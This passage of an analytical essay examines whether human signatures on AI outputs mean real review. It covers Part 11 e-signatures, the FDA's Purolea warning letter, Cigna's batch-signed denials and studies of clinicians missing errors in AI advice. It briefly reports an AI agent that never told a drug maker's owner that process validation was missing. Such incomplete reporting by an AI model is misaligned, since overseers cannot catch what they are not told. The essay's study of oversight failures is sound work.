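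The clinical safety officer is the only one of these signers whose role exists specifically for software. The role comes from two National Health Service standards, DCB0129 for makers of health IT and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. The officer approves a safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use, so the signature covers the product and not each recommendation. The officer has less power than a Qualified Person, because senior management appoints the officer and controls the resources, and neither standard gives the officer a statutory veto over a launch.

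### What an electronic signature proves

When a US quality officer approves a batch on screen, the signature must meet 21 CFR Part 11, FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures. The factory must verify the officer's identity before issuing the signature and may never reassign it to anyone else. Unless the system uses biometrics, the officer signs with at least two components, typically a user name and a password. The signed record must show the officer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The system must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record.

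These rules establish who signed, when, and with what stated intention. If the officer signs for "review", the record proves that the officer claimed to have reviewed the batch. Part 11 does not require the system to confirm that the officer opened the file. The audit trail it requires covers entries and actions that create, change or delete records, but not the reading of them.

Part 11 also makes it easier to sign many records in a row. In one continuous session, the officer must enter both components for the first signature but only one for each signature after that. This is sensible for an officer who has read 20 records and signs them all at the end of the day, but the electronic evidence would look the same if the officer had read none of them.

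A factory could also log reading times, which can reveal that a review never happened but can't show that a review was good. If the officer opened a 300-page record at 14:02 and signed it at 14:12, they spent at most two seconds a page and can't have read it properly. If they signed three hours after opening it, they might have read every page, or they might have been away from the desk.

Part 11 allows only the owner of an electronic signature to use it, so it would be a violation for an assistant to release a batch with the officer's log-in. But the record would show the officer's name, and an inspector might not be able to tell that the assistant had signed.

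Ji proposes a further control for engineering records: every AI-assisted entry stays marked as such and counts only as a proposal until a person formally accepts it. Part 11 has no equivalent, so an approved specification can look the same whether a chemist or a language model drafted it. Ji argues that, with these controls, AI would not change the accountability structure of safety-critical engineering, because the industry already accepts uncertified tools if qualified people verify the output. Ji is right about who answers for an entry, but assumes that the verification works.

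### Purolea and the duty to review

FDA inspected the plant of Purolea, the homeopathic drug maker described earlier, over three days in October 2025. The company did not adequately review the documents that its AI agents had written, which included master production records. A master record is the recipe for every batch of a product, so a mistake in it recurs each time the factory follows it. US rules require one person to prepare and sign the master record and a second person to check and sign it independently.

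FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026 cites the firm for failing to review AI-drafted documents for accuracy and compliance, under the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The letter does not prohibit using AI to draft such documents. The firm would presumably have broken the same rule if it had copied the documents from a textbook without checking them.

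A signature on every document would not have revealed that process validation was missing, because the AI agent had never told the owner about it.

FDA required an authorised person in the quality unit to clear any future AI output, but did not specify what the reviewer should compare it with or how thorough the review should be. It also told the firm that, if it resumes operating, it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation and evaluate its corrections. The consultant may do more to prevent a repeat, because a qualified outsider would know about process validation.

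The plant had many problems besides the AI. In addition to the insects and filth, a loading door opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes, and it did not adequately test ingredients that could contain a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. It also sold products for shingles and genital herpes without approval. A firm this badly run might well have skipped process validation without an AI agent, so the case is poor evidence of how much harm the AI caused.

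Another violation suggests a better rule for relying on AI. Purolea had accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report ingredient test results, without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. US rules let a factory rely on a supplier's results for many tests, but the factory must still test each ingredient's identity itself and confirm the supplier's results at suitable intervals. FDA could require something similar for AI-written documents, such as regular comparisons with documents an expert prepared independently. A factory would then know how often the AI was wrong, which it can't learn from the reviewer's signature.

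### Four conditions for a signature to carry weight

A signature is good evidence for a decision only if the signer would probably have refused to sign a bad one. This requires at least four things:

- authority to refuse, without needing permission or suffering for it;
- competence to recognise a wrong answer, including one that leaves something out;
- access to the underlying evidence, and not only to the software's account of it;
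- enough time to examine that evidence.

Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. An expert can't review a patient's history in ten seconds, and a novice may not know what to look for even with a whole day. Meeting all four doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since the manager who fitted the windscreen seems to have been qualified and had the catalogue within reach.

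Laws that require a named signer usually do more to secure the signer's authority and competence than their access and time. The Qualified Person can refuse to certify a batch, and the directive specifies which degrees qualify someone for the role. US drug rules require an adequate number of qualified staff but do not set a minimum time for a review. European aircraft maintenance rules go further by requiring the organisation to plan staff hours to match the work and to consider human limitations when it organises shifts. A drug factory could do something similar by checking whether its officers have enough hours to read the records due for release.

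### Signing insurance denials in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected some claims. A system called PxDx compared the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for denial. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

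According to the report, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former company doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Reviewing that many at five minutes each would have taken 5,000 hours, the monthly work of about 30 people.

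Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI and sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests and procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care because of it.

The doctors had the required medical training. They presumably also had formal authority to approve a claim, but it is less clear how free they were to use it. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who handled other kinds of cases, told ProPublica in 2024 that the company had threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Cigna said it did not allow its medical directors to rubber-stamp denials. On the reported figures, the PxDx sign-offs clearly failed the other two conditions, because the doctors did not look at the evidence and 1.2 seconds would have been too little time to assess it.

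Cigna's defence is partly convincing if PxDx only compared codes. A computer does that more reliably than a doctor, and having a doctor check the same two codes again would add little. But in that case the rule made the decision, so the evidence should have been about the rule, including how often it rejected tests that patients needed. One patient in the report, Nick van Terheyden, had a vitamin D blood test because of bone pain, and it revealed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay until an outside reviewer overruled it months later. A doctor who read his file might have seen the reason for the test, which comparing codes did not reveal.

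Cigna could not rely on complaints to find claims the rule had wrongly rejected. An internal document estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal, according to ProPublica.

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The patients say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would make the decision, and a central question is whether signing a batch of denials counts as doing so. In March 2025, the court dismissed some claims and let others proceed, but did not decide whether Cigna had acted unlawfully.

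California has since passed a law, in force from January 2025, under which only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional, not AI, may deny care as medically unnecessary. The professional must consider the patient's own circumstances, but the law doesn't set a minimum time per case, so an insurer could still give its doctors too little time to do this.

### Blame and the motive to check

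A signer who lacks the time or evidence to catch a mistake can still be blamed for it because of the signature. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame, protecting the system's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the system.

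One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had received power to open, not its position. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the plant's instruments had misled them. The quality officer would be in a similar position if the assistant's summary omitted the temperature excursion on page 212 and the factory allowed ten minutes for the review.

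The argument for a named signer is that nobody will check unless somebody is clearly responsible. If a doctor, a hospital and a software company share the blame for an error, each may expect the others to look for it. A signer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to check the file, and a reason to refuse to sign when the employer does not allow enough time.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, supports both arguments. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators also faulted the company for weak safety management and poor oversight of its drivers. The driver bore responsibility, but punishing her alone would not have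 corrected the conditions Uber had set.

A simple calculation shows when responsibility can motivate a signer. As before, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d*₁ the share of errors that a full review catches and *d*₀ the share caught at a glance. Let *c* be the extra time that a full review takes, and *L* the personal cost of letting an error through, measured in the same units. A signer who cared only about their own interests would do the full review if

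*e* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *L* > *c*.

In the earlier illustration, a full review of a batch takes 170 minutes longer than following the assistant's links. If *e* is 1%, *d*₁ is 80% and *d*₀ is 20%, the full review is worthwhile only if the officer considers a missed error at least as bad as losing about 470 hours, or 12 working weeks. The threat of losing a licence could easily be enough. If a better model cuts *e* to 0.1%, the figure rises to about 4,700 hours, more than two years of work. The formula understates professionals' motives, since most also care about patients and take pride in their work. But the incentive still weakens as errors become rarer.

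If a full review catches no more errors than a glance does, *d*₁ − *d*₀ is zero and no penalty can make the review worthwhile. Elish describes this situation, in which the signer can only absorb blame. The argument for undivided responsibility therefore holds only for errors that a signer could find with reasonable effort.

Sharing responsibility with the developer doesn't have to weaken the signing officer's motive to review carefully. A court could hold the officer fully responsible for skipping a page they had time to read, and the developer fully responsible for an error that no reasonable reading would have revealed. Deciding afterwards whether the officer should have caught an error is difficult, because it requires evidence of what a careful reviewer would have caught.

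### The 2026 dispute over who should answer for medical AI

In comments on FDA's discussion paper about generative AI devices, groups representing American doctors and hospitals asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 22 October 2026). The American Hospital Association (AHA) had already asked FDA in December 2025 for standards that would have vendors and developers measure how devices perform after deployment.

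This request covers only part of what doctors worry about. FDA can require a maker to test and monitor a device, but patients' claims for compensation depend mostly on state law, so a doctor could still face a malpractice suit over software whose maker had met every FDA requirement. The request also would not cover software that falls outside FDA's definition of a device, and some software falls outside it because a doctor is supposed to be able to review its advice.

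The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, has worked on both problems. On 13 October it released a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria resemble the conditions for a meaningful signature, and under them a doctor who can't see a model's inputs would bear less responsibility than one who can.

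The AMA then addressed liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported that its approach divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can make a hospital or doctor cover the vendor's losses when a patient sues. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reported that an AMA issue brief divides responsibility among the same three groups.

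On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that goes further. It would protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, as NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reported. It would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable for defective products. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, adds that the AMA wants to protect doctors who use a tool as intended, require AI companies to carry liability insurance, and have product limitations and performance data disclosed. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and others that require a particular product to be held responsible for the harmful errors that result.

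The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to check those inputs, in which case the signature would not meet the condition that the signer has access to the evidence.

The state medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, are stricter. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the doctor solely liable for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA favours shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by how much the boards' guidelines emphasised doctors. He suggested that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly, and also pointed to developers. The boards' position makes more sense for discipline than for compensation, because a board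 can suspend a careless doctor but has no power over a software company.

Contracts can also leave responsibility with the doctor. Bettelheim cites an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening program, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. According to the case record on Justia, clinic staff entered test data, the software produced a report, and the doctor used medical judgement to develop a treatment plan. A contract can thus give the doctor final responsibility without providing any means of checking the report. One case does not establish a general rule, and Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

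Industry's comments to FDA mainly addressed evidence, not who should compensate patients. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants risk ratings to reflect urgency, how far users rely on the device, and "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between an output and a clinical action. Presence and qualifications are easy to document, but they don't guarantee a careful review, since the Cigna doctors had both.

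The AMA's two protections for doctors would affect review differently. Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would strengthen their authority to refuse it, because they would no longer have to fear a lawsuit for doing so. This protection would need limits, since doctors can also be careless in rejecting good advice. Protecting doctors who follow the advice could remove a reason to check it.

Much would depend on the words "as intended". If a product's intended use includes an independent review by the doctor, a doctor who approves its advice without reading it has not used it as intended and should lose the protection. But a maker could write a long list of checks into its instructions, knowing that no clinic has time for them, and blame the doctor for skipping one. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting doctors who carry out the checks that the maker has shown they can fit into a normal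 working day.

If FDA accepted less evidence for a device because a person reviews its output, and new laws freed that reviewer from liability, the device could reach patients without anyone being accountable for the review. The hospital could take some of that responsibility, because it decides how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. The AMA would hold hospitals responsible when they require a particular product, but a hospital can also pressure doctors to use a product by setting a schedule they can't meet without it.

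## How well people catch errors in AI advice

Rules that give credit for human review rarely address how often the reviewer catches mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving professionals AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they decide. The share of decisions that are correct when the advice is wrong estimates the detection rate, *d*, and the share that are wrong when the advice is right estimates the wrong-override rate, *r*. Both estimates are imperfect because a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis without looking at the wrong advice counts as having caught the error, and one who would have got the case wrong anyway counts as having overridden good advice.

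### Doctors given faulty advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

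Physicians with sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, so *r* was about 10%. The other group, which received sound advice in three cases and flawed advice in three, did so in 76.1%. If this group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it got about 62% of the flawed ones right. The study's adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points between the groups implies 54%. Both figures overstate how well reviewers caught errors, because they include physicians who never looked at the advice. If those physicians did as well as the first group, the ones who did consult the model got 38% to 49% of the flawed cases right.

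Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a more routine task. They asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation, without saying which four contained serious errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*), so *d* was about 33%. Only one doctor corrected all four.

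Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for stomach flu, and only five doctors noticed. The last two drafts were dangerous because of what they left out, as was the batch-record assistant's answer that didn't mention page 212.

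At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each flawed draft unchanged, so at least four doctors per draft edited the message and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been misled. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

Clinical experience made a large difference in an October 2026 study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong, typically by around 40 percentage points.

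Fourth- and fifth-year residents, all of whom had completed a breast radiology rotation, recommended the right next step in 89% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 91% when it was right. For less experienced residents, the figures were 45% and 77%. In cancer cases, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% with a correct estimate to 48% with a wrong one. Each group had only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to ignore. A maker that measured *d* with specialists could not assume the same value for trainees working at night.

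### Mammograms and aircraft

Psychologists knew about the problem long before language models, and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible too. The best-known medical experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. In the next 40 cases, 12 suggestions were wrong.

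Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped here too, but even the very experienced radiologists made mistakes more than half the time after seeing a wrong suggestion, possibly because they followed it.

People may be reacting to advice in general, whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. If people react this way in factories too, a quality officer might also follow a colleague's bad recommendation. However, the factory can interview the colleague and check their qualifications,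 and one colleague's bad habit does not affect every batch in the company.

The most encouraging detection rates come from cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features. The cadets answered first, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where cadets could check the advice against the picture, the researchers estimated that they switched to wrong AI advice 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education.

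These figures put *d* at no more than 92% and 82%. The true values are probably lower, because someone who started with the wrong answer and then received the same wrong advice had no reason to switch. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to the paper, but this is not a usable estimate of *r*. For cadets, the figure covers 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" were probably cases in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI then recommended.

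Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, where they got 77% correct compared with 52% for the public, although the estimates adjust for this difference.

### Do explanations help?

FDA expects makers of unregulated decision support to explain the basis for each recommendation, so it matters whether explanations help people find errors. According to Tan, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The participants were members of the public, not professionals at work, and they judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions.

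In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers neither corrected GPT-4's mistakes nor added any.

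Radiologists who saw the AI's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while a list of five possible diagnoses barely improved accuracy. When the list's first choice was wrong, radiologists still adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because five options looked like a complete set. They adopted a wrong single diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases and a wrong diagnosis with reasoning in 30%.

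Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the single diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists rejected about the same share of wrong answers with or without the reasoning. They accepted more of the correct answers with reasoning (91% to 94%) than without it (81% to 90%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The benefit over a single diagnosis therefore seems to come from fewer AI errors (a lower *e*) and fewer rejections of correct answers (a lower *r*), with no visible improvement in the share of errors caught (*d*).

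Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. With reasoning, the model was wrong in 20% of cases. The radiologists rejected 70% of these wrong diagnoses, but they also rejected at most about 9% of the correct ones, which would have added errors in up to 7.4% of all cases. If they did worse than the model overall, they must have replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one in fewer than 7.4% of cases, which is less than 37% of the model's mistakes.

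### The measured rates

The table lists the results that allow a conversion. "At most" marks studies that show how often people rejected wrong advice but not how often they ended up with the right answer. The last column compares review with following the AI without review. Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *r* / (*d* + *r*), which is the earlier break-even condition rearranged.

| Reviewers and task | Share of advice that was wrong | *d* | *r* | Review helps only if *e* exceeds |
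|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians diagnosing written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 50% | 54–62%, inferred | 10% | 13–15% |
| Primary-care doctors editing messages (Biro and colleagues) | 22% | 33% | Not reported | – |
| Junior radiology residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | About 50% | 45% | 23% | 33% |
| Senior radiology residents (same study) | About 50% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Radiologists shown one diagnosis (Spitzer and colleagues) | 25% | At most 69–75% | 10–19% | – |
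| Radiologists shown a ranked list (same study) | 35% | At most 20–37% | 12–25% | – |
| Radiologists shown reasoning (same study) | 20% | At most 70% | 6–9% | – |
| Cadets identifying aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | About 50% | At most 92% | Not usable | – |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Very experienced radiologists (same study) | 30% | 46% | 18% | 28% |

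No study in the table supports assuming that reviewers catch nearly everything, as the aviation method in effect does. The studies' results also vary so widely that a maker could justify almost any value of *d* by choosing a convenient study.

The figures for *r* equally weaken the case for human review. Even for the senior residents, review would help only if more than 9% of the advice were wrong. If the batch-record assistant made errors on 2% of batches, an officer who caught every error would still do more harm than good with an *r* above about 2%. The comparison with the residents is too harsh on the officer, because the researchers chose difficult cases, some of which the reviewers would have got wrong without any advice. A quality officer would presumably misjudge far fewer ordinary batches, but a factory that claims credit for review should be able to show this.

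### When AI helps and when people ignore it

AI advice can improve results overall even if people miss many of its errors, because only some of the advice is wrong. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists drew conclusions from the written findings of brain MRI scans, first alone and then with the language model DeepSeek-R1. They changed their conclusion in 128 of 500 cases, and 104 of the changes were correct. If the other 24 each replaced a right answer with a wrong one, accuracy rose from 77% to 93%.

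In another trial, access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians with GPT-4 and their usual resources scored 76%, against 74% for physicians without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group, so the physicians who had access to it made little use of the good advice available.

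An August 2026 article in Medical Economics reports a similar pattern across many studies. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Where AI outperformed people, adding a human check made the results worse. The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice from software even when it is more accurate, which it says is strongest among highly trained experts. In the table, however, the more experienced radiologists and residents overrode correct advice less often than their juniors, with differences ranging from slight to large.

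A reviewer cannot solve the problem with a simple rule about whom to trust. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, counted who was right when radiologists and an AI disagreed. The AI was right in 174 of 319 disagreements with consultants, or 55%, and in 67% of those with junior residents. If the consultants had always deferred to the AI, they would have gained 174 correct readings and lost 145. Most of the benefit would have to come from recognizing when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which is the skill the wrong-advice experiments measure.

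Advice can also do harm when the AI is not good at the task. In a field experiment with 758 management consultants, cited by Siddique, AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. People who have seen the AI succeed at similar tasks may have little way of knowing which ones it can't do.

### Loss of skill

Even a good measurement of *d* may become outdated if reviewers lose skill. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

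If the AI caused the drop, that matters directly for errors of omission, because when the software fails to mark a polyp, the patient depends on the doctor to find it unaided. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is about a fifth. If *d* for polyps the software misses fell in proportion, a doctor who used to catch 60% of them would catch 47%.

The study doesn't establish the cause, because the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. Critics, including Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Fatigue might therefore explain why doctors found fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for people who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures to lose much skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which could be easier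 to reverse.

The more common danger may be that new staff never learn the skill. The junior residents caught half as many errors as the seniors, who presumably learned by reading many cases themselves. If trainees always see the AI's answer first, a hospital's senior staff in ten years could catch only as many errors as today's juniors. None of these studies lasted long enough to test this.

### Which remedies work

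#### Deciding before seeing the advice

In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first therefore seems worthwhile only when the AI is often wrong, because people also reject more of its correct findings.

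When people see the advice also affects how much it helps. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnostic accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Reading the whole record before seeing the advice better protects a quality officer from the assistant's omissions, but also makes its correct recommendations less useful.

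#### Displayed uncertainty

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, is the most direct test of a remedy for faulty language-model advice. Like the Pakistani trial, it had six cases, with serious errors in three of the recommendations, but the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and a number and a traffic-light colour showing how reliable each recommendation was likely to be. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

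If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. That would be substantial, but the score combines several aspects of reasoning, so it doesn't give a value of *d*.

The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. The researchers had inserted errors into otherwise sound advice for these models to detect. Real errors might be harder for them to detect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. The light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis, which would give the physician a new reason to accept it. The remedy needs to be tested on errors that the model makes naturally, like those that the radiologists saw in the study of explanations.

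#### Training

The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training in AI and still did much worse with faulty advice. Such training is therefore not enough, though it may still help, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject helps. Senior residents did better than junior ones, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathology staff, found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI.

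Training is therefore a slow remedy. A factory can teach an officer about language models in a week, but teaching one to notice when a batch record looks wrong takes years.

#### A second reader

Two independent reviewers should catch more errors than one. If each catches 33% of errors, as the doctors editing messages did, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 56%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because some errors are hard for nearly everyone to spot. Three quarters of those doctors missed the child's ketoacidosis, so a second doctor would often have missed it too.

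Breast screening uses two readers, and hospitals have tried replacing one with an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined human second readers who followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader decided correctly were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. This is evidence against a general human tendency to trust machine advice too much. Final decisions were still correct slightly less often with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

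The study also describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. The cancer detection rate stayed about the same, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements. An AI that reads separately can't bias the other reader, but it still adds work when the two disagree.

#### More time and less effort

None of these experiments varied the number of cases per hour, although that is one of the easiest things for an employer to change. In the pathology study, which comes closest, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. For half the images, a timer counted down from ten seconds.

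The AI improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of the assisted estimates, a participant who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. These switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and participants relied more on the AI. The 7% looks smaller than the figures in the table because it is a share of all assisted estimates. If the AI had been wrong about a quarter of the images, for instance, 28% of its errors would have overturned a correct judgement.

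The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when they had a favourable view of AI or when a correction took extra work. Requiring officers to explain a decision only when they disagree with the assistant, as in the earlier example, adds this kind of work.

### What the experiments leave out

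In the experiments in the table, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. Researchers need many errors to get measurable results from a few dozen participants, but a hospital would soon stop using an AI that was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This supports the earlier argument that *d* falls as *e* does, and suggests that these experiments overstate how often people catch errors at work. The experiments don't show by how much, because none of them tested the same reviewers at both a high and a low rate of wrong advice, such as 20% and 0.2%.

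Most of the experiments also tested errors of commission, in which the AI gives a wrong answer, rather than errors of omission, in which it fails to mention something. The cadets, for example, had no chance to notice an omission. The two message drafts that missed an emergency are a small exception, and doctors did badly on at least one of them.

Other differences could help doctors catch more errors in real life than in simulations. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and has a second chance to find the error if the patient gets worse. Participants in a simulation also know that nobody will be hurt, so they may not try as hard.

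Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the AI's draft messages. They were hardly deferring to the AI, but the figure does not show how carefully they read the drafts they used. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's report and those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is little help in estimating *d*, because the researchers did not measure what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

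Electrocardiographs, which have long printed an automatic interpretation beside the trace, provide a figure for *d* from real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of patients whom the machine had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians could have checked the diagnosis against the trace in a minute or two, but they accepted it in about a quarter of cases, so *d* was about 75%. Unnecessary drugs were given to 10% of the patients.

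## Reliance that a reviewer cannot check, and ways to bring it inside the boundary

A clinician can compare an electrocardiograph's printed diagnosis with the trace in a minute or two. A quality officer who wants to know whether an AI summary has left anything out of a batch record has to read the record, which takes about three hours in the earlier illustration. The value of a human check therefore depends on how much work the output takes to check, and this can vary greatly between outputs from the same assistant.

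### Four ways to check an output

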